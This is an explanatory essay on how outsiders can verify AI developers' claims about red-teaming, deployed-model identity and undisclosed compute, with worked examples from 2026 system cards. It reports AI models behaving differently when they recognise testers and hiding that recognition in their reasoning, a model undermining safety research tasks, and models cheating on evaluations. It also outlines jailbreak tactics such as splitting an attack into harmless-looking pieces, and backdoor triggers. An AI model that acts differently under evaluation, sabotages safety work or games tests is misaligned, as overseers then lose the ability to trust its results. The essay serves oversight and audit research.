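# Verifying AI Developers' Claims About Red-Teaming, Model Identity and Hidden Compute

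## What does it take for an outsider to verify a developer's claim?

AI developers are the companies that train artificial intelligence models and offer them to others. Most of what the public knows about the safety of a leading model comes from the company that made it, and the company did the relevant work behind closed doors. Many other assurances rest on three claims in particular:

- The company tried hard, and in good faith, to find out what harm its model could do.
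- The model that customers use is the same one that the company tested and described.
- The company has no data centre and no training project that it has kept secret.

An outsider is anyone the developer does not control, such as a user, researcher, auditor, regulator or foreign government. What outsiders can see determines how far they can check the developer's claims about red-teaming, model identity and hidden compute.

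A model consists of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Developers save many versions of the weights as they go, and each saved version is a snapshot. A closed model's weights stay on servers the developer controls, and outside programs use the model through an API, an interface that accepts requests and returns answers. The answers come from the deployed system, which includes the weights and everything else that shapes an answer, such as standing instructions, filters, software that routes requests between models, numerical precision and tools like web search. When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a document reporting the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

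Many of those tests are red-teaming, which means trying to make the model do harm or fail in order to find its weaknesses. Red-teaming depends on elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or extra training. Both require compute, the processing power used to train or run AI models. Engineers measure the compute used in a training run in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations.

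### Effort, identity and absence

The red-teaming claim is about effort and intent. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) describes a red team exercise as a structured effort to find flaws in a plan, an organisation or a technical system, often by people who adopt an attacker's mindset. Effort comes in degrees, so there is no clear point at which "we tested it hard" becomes true. Failures after release are also weak evidence against the claim. If a stranger gets a model to write working malware a week after release, the company evidently missed a weakness or failed to fix it, but careful people miss things too. If nobody breaks the model after release, that may be luck.

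The second claim is that two things are identical. Its simplest form, that two sets of weights match, is the easiest of the three claims to settle, because anyone with both files could compare them number by number. Outsiders normally have neither file. "The same model" can also mean several things. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "configuration drift" for cases where the snapshot stays fixed while the system around it changes. Switching on a new tool, relaxing a filter, or changing the routing for some users at some times of day can materially change how easy the system is to misuse. To be checkable, an identity claim therefore has to specify what must match (the weights alone or the whole deployed system), for which customers and over what period, so that one genuine mismatch would refute it.

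"No hidden compute" means that the company has declared every cluster of chips it uses anywhere in the world, and what it does there. A single undeclared training cluster refutes this claim, but no single observation proves it, because an inspector who finds nothing amiss in one hall has learned only about that hall. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists this asymmetric burden of proof among the basic difficulties of checking AI agreements between states. The red-teaming claim also includes a smaller claim of absence, that the company left no bad result out of its report.

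### How strong is a piece of evidence?

An observation supports a claim to the extent that it is likelier if the claim is true than if the claim is false. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(observation, if the claim is true) ÷ P(observation, if the claim is false)

An outsider updates an opinion by multiplying the prior odds by this ratio. If the outsider starts at even odds and the evidence has a ratio of 20, the new odds are 20 to 1, or a probability of about 95 percent. Evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, even if it looks official.

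Some invented numbers show why it is hard to verify that a developer has no hidden data centre. Suppose a search would find such a data centre, if one existed, with probability *d*. Ignoring false alarms, the search is certain to come back empty if there is no hidden data centre, and has a 1 − *d* chance of coming back empty if there is one. The ratio of these two probabilities, 1/(1 − *d*), measures how strongly an empty search supports the developer's claim. Searching a tenth of the possible hiding places gives a ratio of 1/0.9, or about 1.1, which raises the probability that the claim is true from 50 percent to only 53 percent. A ratio of 20 requires a search with a 95 percent chance of finding the data centre if it exists. Repeating the search helps only if the repeats have different blind spots. Ten satellite passes, each with an independent 50 percent chance of spotting the site, would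 give a combined ratio of about 1,000. But if a fifth of the possible sites look like ordinary warehouses from above, more passes cannot raise the ratio above 5.

A company's bare statement has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because an honest company would announce that it had tested thoroughly and so would most dishonest ones. A heavy penalty for lying raises the ratio, since fewer companies will then make the statement when it is false.

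A document is somewhat better evidence, because detail gives a liar more to invent and more chances to contradict a log or a former employee. But a long document can still leave out important results. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, conceded in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that with the company's model cards and risk reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took this as an admission that a report's length doesn't show how complete it is. Simple arithmetic supports Ball's point. If a company reports the ten best of fifty results, all ten may be genuine, but an unsafe model might easily have produced ten good results too.

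The strength of an outsider's test depends on how often a false claim would pass it. If a true claim nearly always passes and a false one passes one time in twenty, a pass multiplies the odds that the claim is true by about 20. A pass may be much weaker evidence if the system can recognise the tester. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, kept the tasks fixed and varied who the model seemed to be talking to. When that person appeared to work at an AI lab, the models tended to give more cautious answers, and their reasoning tended to be longer and more critical, though the effects were small on average. A bigger problem for testers is that newer models no longer reveal in their written reasoning that they have recognised the person, as older ones sometimes did. *Position* (2026), a paper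 on the limits of behavioural testing, uses the term "fragile assurance" for informative methods that people routinely treat as more conclusive than they are. Among other remedies, it proposes that governments demand only the assurances that current methods can support.

A technical proof can push the ratio very high. With a hash commitment, for example, a developer publishes a short code computed from a file. Nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same code, so a file that matches later is almost certainly the original. But if a cheating developer has one chance in a hundred of defeating the mechanism, through a stolen key or a flawed chip, the ratio can be at most 100, however sound the mathematics. In 2020 Brundage and colleagues noted that researchers had already found ways to break some of the assumptions behind secure enclaves, which are isolated areas of a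 chip meant to protect a program from the rest of the machine. A proof also covers only the statement it proves. For example, a proof that two weight files match doesn't show what filters sit in front of the model or how hard anyone tested it.

### Careless, selective or deceiving

When a claim is false, the likelihood of a given observation depends on why the claim is false. So every check relies on an assumption about the developer, often an unstated one.

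A careless company may publish a false claim that it believes, because an engineer deployed the wrong snapshot or the test team ran an outdated script. Its records may be untidy, but they haven't been falsified. An auditor who reads the logs and reruns a few evaluations has a good chance of finding the mistake, because nobody is trying to stop them.

A company can mislead an auditor with authentic records. It may run many evaluations and report only the flattering ones, or test hardest where it expects good results. Authenticating the records won't reveal this, so the auditor needs to see the full set of evaluations or at least choose the sample. The same problem arises with products. Brundage and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper of "portfolio blindness", in which auditors examine a well-controlled flagship while a riskier internal model or a customer's special version goes unexamined.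 A true finding about the flagship then misleads anyone who applies it to the whole company.

A deceiving company forges logs, serves a different model when it recognises a tester, or moves work to chips the auditors don't know about. Its paperwork counts for very little, since it would look the same whether or not the claims were true. Rerunning the published evaluations would catch a careless company, but a deceiving one can prepare a special copy of the model for the rerun. Reruns also only partly work against a selective company, because they confirm the scores it reported without revealing the ones it left out. Auditors need evidence that the company cannot fabricate, such as physical inspections, measurements signed by the chips, or testimony from staff.

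Some deceivers are more determined than others, and Harack and colleagues design their treaty checks for what cryptographers call a covert adversary, one that cheats when it thinks it can get away with it. A high enough chance of detection will keep such an actor honest. Harack and colleagues quote George Shultz, who as US Secretary of State told the Senate during its 1988 review of a nuclear missile treaty that "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification". Shultz still judged the treaty's successive layers of procedures to be enough.

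### Where the idea of verifiable claims comes from

The effort to make AI developers' claims checkable owes much to a 2020 report by Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and colleagues, which grew out of an April 2019 workshop in San Francisco. Technology companies had by then published many ethical principles, but outsiders had little way to tell whether anyone followed them. The report argues that people board aircraft because they trust the technologies, norms, laws and institutions that support aviation safety, not because of the manufacturer's publicity.

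The report defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood can be assessed using evidence and arguments. The claim doesn't have to be proven with certainty, but it must be precise. A critic can test very little in a promise like "we will act in society's interests". The report borrows a scheme from safety engineering, common in aviation and nuclear power, that separates the claim, the evidence, and the argument linking them. This helps because the argument is often the weak part. A log may be good evidence that 1,000 hours of red-teaming took place, but the developer still has to argue that the red-teaming was thorough.

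The report discusses early forms of all three claims. Red-teaming is one of the ten mechanisms it recommends, but having a red team makes a company more credible only if effective methods exist and the company demonstrably uses them. The report also says that a cloud service could secretly run a less powerful model than it advertises. It suggests that an auditor might uncover unreported work by noticing that a company has more computing power than it reportedly used on a project. OpenAI announced in its own summary that it would look to adopt several of the mechanisms.

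The report acknowledges three limits of the approach. Narrow properties are easier to verify than general ones, but the public mostly cares about the general ones. A claim that could be checked may go unchecked because nobody demands it. And if a claim is false, the people it harms may lack the power to do anything about it.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage later left OpenAI and in January 2026 launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that argues for outside audits of the leading developers, as Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reported. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes it as a research institute that plans to run pilot audits rather than a standing auditor. The same month, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit can justify.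 Higher levels require auditors to have deeper access, spend more time and take less on trust.

At **AAL-1 (limited assurance)**, auditors query several versions of one system through an API, can switch off some safety filters, and read a limited set of internal documents. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, basic failures in safeguards, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documentation. They will miss undisclosed systems, intentional concealment, and abilities that take sophisticated elicitation, because they accept the company's statements largely at face value.

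At **AAL-2 (moderate assurance)**, auditors get partial access to the model's internals, samples of training and testing logs, and interviews with staff in several departments. They rerun a sample of the company's evaluations to check that it carried them out as described, which lets them detect cherry-picking. They also build statistical signatures of the models they examine and compare these with the models the company serves to customers. They do not catch problems outside the sample, undisclosed training runs, or sophisticated fraud.

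At **AAL-3 (high assurance)**, auditors have full access to all models and the authority to examine any system or decision, over several years. They also do compute accounting, which means checking that the reported uses of a set of chips add up to all the computation those chips could have done. This should reveal most concealment, including undisclosed major training runs. Auditors could still miss concealment that relies on compromised monitoring equipment, tampering in the chip supply chain, or collusion among several parties.

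**AAL-4 (very high assurance)** uses a standard of proof taken from arms control. It relies on attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the software and model it has loaded, and on logs that reveal tampering. Inspectors arrive unannounced and take sample chips apart. Several audit teams work without shared dependencies, and whistleblowers can earn bounties for reporting unaccounted-for compute. This level aims to catch deliberate deception, including even fairly small hidden training runs and secret copies of a system with the safeguards removed. A developer could still evade detection with a wholly new technique or by exploiting an unknown flaw in long-trusted cryptography.

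| Level | Typical length | Estimated cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 | What first becomes checkable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable, with early pilots complete | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, given investment | Match between deployed and examined model |
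| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 | Undisclosed major training runs |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 | Deliberate deception |

Brundage and colleagues say their cost estimates carry "very high uncertainty", and the later dates depend on serious investment starting soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They call AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible, so the 2027 dates look more like hopes than forecasts.

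The three claims first become checkable at different levels of the AAL scale, roughly as their logical form would suggest. Auditors can check model identity at AAL-2, because they only need to compare two things they can obtain. They can't check for undisclosed training until AAL-3, where they can try to account for everything the chips did. Even at that level, the sample conclusion from Brundage and colleagues rules out only undisclosed runs above an agreed size.

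How much of a red-teaming claim auditors can verify depends on the assurance level. At AAL-1, they can attack the model themselves, which gives them direct evidence about the model but only indirect evidence about the company's effort. At AAL-2, they can establish that the reported tests took place and look for signs that the company picked the flattering ones to report. They need AAL-4 to rule out deliberate deception and establish that the company acted in good faith.

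The entry points are also minimums. At AAL-2 the auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, so a match between the deployed model and the examined one is good evidence against a mix-up but weaker evidence against a planned substitution. Anyone who suspects a planned substitution needs the attested hardware of AAL-4 for the identity claim too. "Independently verified" therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the verifier allowed for active deception by the developer.

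*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites the four levels among existing proposals for outside verification, but objects that none of the proposals audits whether the people involved understand their own systems. This gap matters most for the careless company, whose staff may give wrong answers that they sincerely believe.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach behind California's frontier AI law, SB 53, as letting companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify it. It adds that the state still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. In September 2026 Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that Anthropic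 was giving them permanent access to its safety practices. According to Krywko, the evaluators would have the right to publish and access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. Krywko also found that no standard yet exists for a rigorous AI audit.

Standing access of this sort is closer to AAL-3 than to the short engagements at lower levels, but critics question its independence. Anthropic would keep a right to redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, though not findings that are merely unfavourable. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that reserving such a right in a first proposal already reveals the company's intentions. He also doubts that auditors can achieve much with documents alone, and wants access to people above all. But he warns that auditors who share an office and Friday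 drinks with the staff may find it harder to criticise them, a danger the law professor Lilian Edwards calls "cultural capture". AAL-3, as Brundage and colleagues define it, tries to combine access with independence. Auditors may interview all relevant personnel, someone other than the company must pay them, and a separate oversight body receives their unredacted reports.

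## What do published safety reports show about the red-teaming behind them?

Anyone without an auditor's access has to judge a developer's red-teaming mainly from its system card. Nobody can observe good faith directly, but outsiders can ask whether the testing met conditions that a company trying to find problems would probably have set. The table lists six of these conditions and what readers can normally learn about each, judging by system cards that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026.

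| Condition | Why it bears on good faith | What a system card normally reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Testers had enough time, skill and independence | Rushed or dependent testers find less, or report less | Names of outside firms, sometimes hours or request counts; little about the people or their terms |
| Testers could use a version without safeguards | Filters can hide what the model is able to do | Usually yes, at least for tests of dangerous abilities |
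| The company took elicitation seriously | A feeble attempt makes a dangerous model look harmless | Budgets and settings for some tests |
| The company set a stopping rule in advance | Otherwise it can stop, or retest, when that suits it | Limits on single tests, rarely a rule for the whole effort |
| The company disclosed failures | Every serious search finds some | Some failures, which the developer has chosen and graded |
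| Findings changed the release | Testing that can't change anything is a formality | Broad changes, seldom the fix for a particular finding |

Without a stopping rule, a company can retest until it gets the result it wants. Suppose an unsafe model has a one-in-five chance of passing a round of tests by luck. If the team may run up to five rounds and report the first pass, the model has a 67 percent chance of passing (1 − 0.8⁵). The team can avoid this by writing down beforehand how long testing will last and what result would delay the release.

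None of the six conditions proves good faith, but meeting them is some evidence of it. A company that pays skilled outsiders to attack an unprotected model, and commits itself to acting on what they find, runs a real risk of learning about problems it must then address. A company that was red-teaming only for show would rather avoid that risk.

### One red-teaming section, line by line

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights, on 1 September. Fable 5.1, the public version, has extra safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these safeguards for vetted customers. The account of how testers attacked Fable's cyber safeguards takes up less than four pages.

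It opens with the finding that Anthropic has seen no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak (a jailbreak is any technique for getting round a model's safeguards). Anthropic grades jailbreaks by how far they take attackers beyond their existing abilities, how many different tasks they work on, how much effort an attack then takes, and how easily attackers could discover the technique. A critical jailbreak is bad on all four counts, so a jailbreak could be serious without being critical. Anthropic adds that the earlier Fable 5 has had no critical jailbreak either. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a jailbreak technique had led the US government to impose export controls on that generation of models. They returned to service on 1 July with a filter that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. Anthropic evidently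 doesn't rate that technique as critical, so its finding doesn't mean that no jailbreak has caused serious concern.

Anthropic next describes an in-house test in which a language model without safeguards plays the role of a human red-teamer. This attacker can send Fable 5.1 up to 400 requests per session, is told when a filter has blocked it, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. Each task has a concrete goal inside a sealed test environment, such as encrypting a victim's files and contacting the attacker's server, and a program checks whether the attack worked. Anthropic ran the test eight times per model and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. It also listed its changes to the test, including removing two broken tasks and adding seven new ones. The 400-request limit determines when one attack must stop, but Anthropic doesn't say in this section how many successful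 attacks would have delayed the release.

The outside testing is the most informative part. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent roughly 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests trying to get the model to reproduce attacks on publicly known software flaws. That is nearly 90 requests an hour, which suggests that software sent many of them. The section doesn't include the number of testers or describe their experience, so 74 hours could mean one person for two weeks or a team for a day or two.

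Trajectory Labs never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone, but it reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and discounted all 11. In one, the model found and patched a flaw, which company policy allows. In the other ten, the testers split the attack into harmless-looking pieces and never showed Fable the overall aim. Six of those sessions produced no working attack. The other four did, but only after a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps.

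Anthropic volunteered more about its near misses than most companies would, which counts in its favour. But it wants to sell the model, and it also decided which of its contractor's findings were real. Readers can't see the transcripts. Its reassurance rests partly on its prediction that less capable models would do about as well unaided. The obvious control was to give the weaker model the same four tasks without Fable's help, but Anthropic reports no such run in the section.

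Another contractor, 10a Labs, ran over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon. Both firms used tasks from Anthropic's earlier cards. Reusing tasks makes it possible to compare models, but it also gives a developer time to prepare for them. Gray Swan wrote its own tasks, so that concern doesn't apply to its tests. Its automated attacker extracted useful information on two of 200 harmful or borderline questions and produced no working attack in 24 scenarios with flawed code.

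According to the card, Anthropic also measured Mythos 5.1's hacking ability with the safeguards off, and outside evaluators received versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. To check elicitation, Anthropic ran the ExploitBench benchmark in two ways, once letting the model decide when to stop and once telling it to keep trying. The average score was 11.80 out of 16 the first way and 12.61 the second, so stopping early lowered the score only slightly. For another benchmark, Anthropic discloses that the model being tested also judged whether its own attacks had used the intended flaw, a weakness in the grading that readers would be unlikely to guess.

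The card also reports that a version of the model without safeguards reached a threshold, scoring within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, because the test used simulated people as targets and seemed so easy that it couldn't separate strong models. Both objections are reasonable, but they would be more convincing if Anthropic had published them before it saw the score.

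Anthropic says it gave Fable 5.1's filters a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking. It also says it tests to "find and patch jailbreaks", but the red-teaming section doesn't identify any that Anthropic patched before this release. Outside evaluators contribute to launch decisions, but Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself.

### The CAISS analysis of the previous card

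*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* examines the card for the previous generation of these models. It comes from the Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS), part of the Norwegian research institute Simula, and appeared while those models were offline. Anthropic had shut them down for everyone after the US directive barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign staff, from using them. The researchers compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google to assess how open and checkable each one was, but didn't test the models.

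They found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software or proprietary methods, some on very large computing budgets, and some on configurations that the public API doesn't offer. Keeping a method private is the developer's choice, whereas a very expensive test is hard for anyone to repeat, however open the developer is. The scores may still be right in either case, but readers have to take them on trust.

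OpenAI and Google had similar limitations. The researchers rated Anthropic higher than either company for comparing its models with competitors' and for disclosing contamination, which happens when test questions or answers get into the training data and inflate the scores. But they found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contaminated data. Anyone can check for such changes by comparing a developer's successive cards, since the company can't easily withdraw the earlier ones.

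Simula's researchers most sharply criticised Anthropic for reporting declines in Mythos 5's safety results beneath a reassuring headline in the model's card. They called this the clearest sign of a model presented better than the evidence warranted. According to Simula, UK government testers had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning that it worked against attempts to test and evaluate its behaviour. It had also become worse at resisting malicious instructions hidden in other text and at handling self-harm. The researchers saw comparable declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. They also objected that Anthropic had added, without explicitly telling users, a background measure that lowers Mythos 5's performance on some advanced tasks.

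These findings complicate the condition about disclosing failures. Anthropic literally met it, because the CAISS researchers learned of the declines from the card. Anthropic also wrote there that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A company trying to deceive readers would be unlikely to publish either admission. The researchers describe something closer to a company that puts its best results first, which readers can correct for by reading past the summary.

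### Weak elicitation and the 2025 critique

The complaints were more basic a year earlier. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, reviewed reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and found that the companies usually published scores without explaining why those scores showed that the models were safe. For example, OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, yet OpenAI concluded that the model fell below the danger threshold, without saying what score would have changed that conclusion. DeepMind reported results from six multiple-choice tests but gave no human scores for comparison.

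The other complaint was poor elicitation. Meta had tested a model's hacking skills and concluded that they weren't dangerous. When other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5 percent to 100 percent. Stein-Perlman added that Meta's conclusion was right, but that its tests had given it no grounds for that conclusion. Anthropic scored 0.21 with one of its models on a set of AI research tasks, while METR, an independent evaluator, had earlier scored 0.51 with the same model. Anthropic said the two scores were not directly comparable. DeepMind raised its score on a research test from about 0.15 to about 0.72 just by recalculating it to allow several attempts.

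The number of attempts matters because even a small chance of success grows with repeated tries. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent try, it succeeds at least once in *n* tries with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model with a 10 percent chance of solving a task on each try has a 65 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten tries. Someone planning a crime can usually try again, so a single-attempt score understates how much the model can help them.

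A large gap between a developer's score and an outsider's is good evidence that the developer didn't try very hard or lacked the skill to do better, but it is weaker evidence of bad faith. The developer may have chosen a simple setup to compare models fairly, or had too few engineers to build a better one. Stein-Perlman also described the examples as cherry-picked, because companies published too little for a systematic study. A comparison within one company would be better evidence. If a company gives its model elaborate tools and many attempts on the coding tests it advertises, but only one attempt without tools on tests for dangerous capabilities, lack of skill can't explain the difference.

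In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test its newest models, down from months. System cards seldom include the date testers received the final version, so they do little to confirm or refute such a report.

### What has changed since 2025

Developers now publish more about the effort they put into red-teaming. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported using over 700,000 hours of computing on A100-equivalent chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that work across many kinds of request. A thousand such chips would need about a month to do that much work. This is a substantial expense, but the number of hours doesn't measure how effective the search was. OpenAI also said in an August update that it tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort, to find the upper bound, and safety at the lowest setting,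 to reflect most everyday use. Disclosing these settings helps readers avoid mistaking the safety scores for a worst case.

Reports also show more often how results depend on how many times an attacker tries. In one jailbreak test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model passes only if it withstands all *n* attacks. In another, half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of GPT-6 Astra's training, to check that the defences work against unfamiliar attacks. Gray Swan tested whether hidden instructions could hijack the model, and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for the previous model. If all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the rate would be about 0.6 percent per attempt, and a company could have made its model look safer by publishing only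 that figure.

OpenAI has kept a dated list of changes to the Astra card, including corrections to health scores after it found a mistake in the test setup. It also wrote that finding no failures when it tested whether the model obeys restrictions doesn't establish that the model will obey them elsewhere.

A larger change is in what the companies claim. In 2025 they mostly argued that their models lacked dangerous abilities. OpenAI now says that Astra reaches its "Critical" level for hacking, and Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1 could help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Their case for releasing these models depends much more on safeguards, so the quality of the red-teaming matters more than it did in 2025.

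The thresholds remain unclear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviewed Anthropic's November card. For that card, the company gave people 16 hours to work on difficult scientific problems with the model's help. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 in the test of an earlier model. Anthropic decided that the model was still below its second threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what higher number would have crossed the threshold. Stein-Perlman had asked OpenAI the same question a year and a half earlier.

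### Reporting standards

If all developers reported the same details, readers could see what was missing. McCaslin and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard with 28 criteria in six categories and gave examples of good reporting. They argued that reports on chemical and biological tests often contain too little information for third parties to vouch for the tests' quality. Developers can use the criteria as a checklist, and critics can use them to grade finished reports, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) did with three reports from the spring before the standard existed. STREAM's first version covers only chemistry and biology benchmarks, not the open-ended attacks that make up much of red-teaming. A company could also meet every criterion while describing a weak test, but readers could then see that the test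 was weak.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) covers more kinds of testing and starts from the claim that a test is meant to support, because different claims need different setups. To show how much a model can do, evaluators should give it the strongest credible harness, meaning the tools, prompts and control software around the model. To compare two models, they should use the same setup for both. To show that safeguards hold, they should mount the strongest attack a realistic opponent could. By this standard, Anthropic's ExploitBench scores are better evidence of how models compare than of the most a model can do, since Anthropic used the benchmark's own uniform harness.

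OpenAI wants each evaluation report to state:

- the claim under test and what the tasks involved;
- the exact system, including its tools, settings and safeguards;
- the budget in time, attempts, computing and cost;
- the elicitation methods;
- the checks for distorted results, such as a model that cheats, refuses, has seen the answers before or underperforms on purpose.

The budget for a test can change what its result means. When UK government testers raised the budget for one set of hacking tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), performance improved by up to 59 percent and was still rising at the end. OpenAI says evaluators should call such a score a lower bound. Checking for cheating matters as much as the budget. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours, then cut the estimate to about 6 hours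 after reviewers found that some successes came from cheating.

OpenAI's list covers elicitation thoroughly, but it omits who paid the evaluators, how long before release they got the model, and what the developer changed as a result. Those items bear most directly on the evaluators' independence and the effect of their work, so a report could include everything on the list without addressing either. The list is voluntary, and OpenAI wrote it for outside evaluators, not for developers' own cards.

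### The case for confidentiality

OpenAI asks for these details "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", and there is a serious argument for this exception. A full account of a successful jailbreak would let others repeat it. A detailed biology test can show an attacker which steps are hard and how to get past them. Filters and testing software are also expensive to build, and competitors would want to copy them.

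Anthropic redacted passages of its *Risk Report* (2026), an assessment of catastrophic risks published in August. For an earlier report on the Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic showed the redacted text to an internal stress-testing team and to technical staff more broadly, and promised to show it to some external reviewers. It said it would ask all of them whether the redactions were appropriate. This check is sensible, but its value to the public depends on who chose the external reviewers and whether they can publish their answer.

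The argument justifies secrecy about methods, but most of the six conditions don't concern methods. A developer could publish the number of testers, their qualifications, their hours, who paid them and when they received the final model without helping anyone attack the model. It could also safely publish whether they had a version without safeguards, how many attempts they made, and how many breaks they found at each level of severity. Anthropic's account of the 11 candidate breaks even describes the testers' general strategy without printing any prompts. Naming the outside firms also adds some credibility, because their staff could contradict a false account.

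A developer could also publish its stopping rule. If it fears that its test plan would reveal too much, it can publish a hash commitment to the plan before testing starts and show the plan to an auditor afterwards. The auditor could then confirm that nobody changed the threshold after seeing the scores. To show how testing changed the release, the developer could report how many serious breaks testers found, how many it fixed before launch, and why it accepted the rest.

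Readers would need the elicitation methods and the transcripts of successful attacks to judge the testers' skill, but these are harder to publish. Sharing them with a smaller audience may be the best available option. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* notes that several developers already give details of their tests to government AI safety institutes, but it also argues that fuller public reporting would let a wider range of experts spot flaws and suggest better tests.

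## How can outsiders test whether red-teaming was thorough and honest?

Outsiders can go beyond what a developer publishes by attacking the released model themselves. If the developer cooperates, they can also measure how much its red team misses and make it harder to leave out bad results. A few reviewers have had access to a company's internal information and compared it with the public documents.

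### Retesting the released model

Retesting requires the least cooperation from the developer. An outsider picks one claim from the system card, for example that a model won't write working attack code, and repeats the developer's test as closely as the public API allows, with the same prompts, tools and number of attempts. If the result matches the published score, the outsider tries stronger attacks and measures how much the score changes. A small change suggests that the developer searched about as hard as the outsider did, while a large one suggests weak elicitation, as it did with Meta's hacking tests.

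The amount of work it took to break the safeguards also matters. If a lone tester gets past them in an afternoon, the red team probably didn't look very hard, but even a diligent team could easily have missed a weakness that took thousands of users six months to find.

A retest that finds nothing is weaker evidence than it looks. When *n* independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still, at 95 percent confidence, be as high as

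1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. Gray Swan's automated attacker, for instance, produced no working attack on Fable 5.1 in 24 scenarios. By this formula, it might still succeed in up to 12 percent of similar scenarios. Three hundred failures would lower the limit to 1 percent, though only for the kinds of attack that the testers tried.

Some flaws are almost impossible to find from a model's inputs and outputs alone. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, compare such "black-box" testing to doing biology without a microscope. If someone has given a model a backdoor, meaning bad behaviour that appears only after a secret phrase, a tester is unlikely to type that phrase by chance. A tester with access to the model's internals can measure how sensitive its answers are to each part of the input, which may expose the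 phrase. Developers worry that such access would let outsiders steal the model's weights, but Tlaie and Farrell describe an intermediate level of access that lets evaluators run any analysis they like without being able to copy the model.

The public version's filters also make failed attacks hard to interpret. An outsider often can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or a filter stopped the attack, so retesting the product is a weak check on a developer's claim that the underlying model is harmless. And a model may behave better than usual if it detects that it is being tested.

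### Planting flaws and counting the finds

A retest measures the model and gives outsiders only indirect evidence about the red team. To measure the team, an organiser can plant flaws in a copy of the system, such as a password that switches off refusals or a topic that the filters ignore. The red team doesn't know how many flaws were planted or where. It searches with its normal budget, and the organiser counts how many it found. Airport security services do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of ordinary bags.

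Suppose the organiser plants 20 flaws and the team finds 14, a detection rate of 70 percent. With only 20 planted flaws, luck has a large effect on this rate, and the 95 percent interval runs from about 46 to 88 percent. If the team also finds 35 flaws that nobody planted, and finds real flaws at the same rate as planted ones, the system had about 35/0.7 = 50 real flaws, of which 15 remain unfound. Using the ends of the interval instead of 70 percent gives a total of between 40 and 77 real flaws.

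The method's weak point is its assumption that planted flaws are as hard to find as real ones. An organiser can only plant kinds of flaws that somebody has already thought of, and the red team has probably thought of them too. If the team finds 70 percent of the planted flaws but only 20 percent of the real ones, then the 35 real flaws it found are part of a total of 175, and 140 remain unfound. The interval doesn't account for this error, because it covers only chance variation. A team that knows it is being tested may also work harder than usual, so the organiser should mix the planted flaws into routine work.

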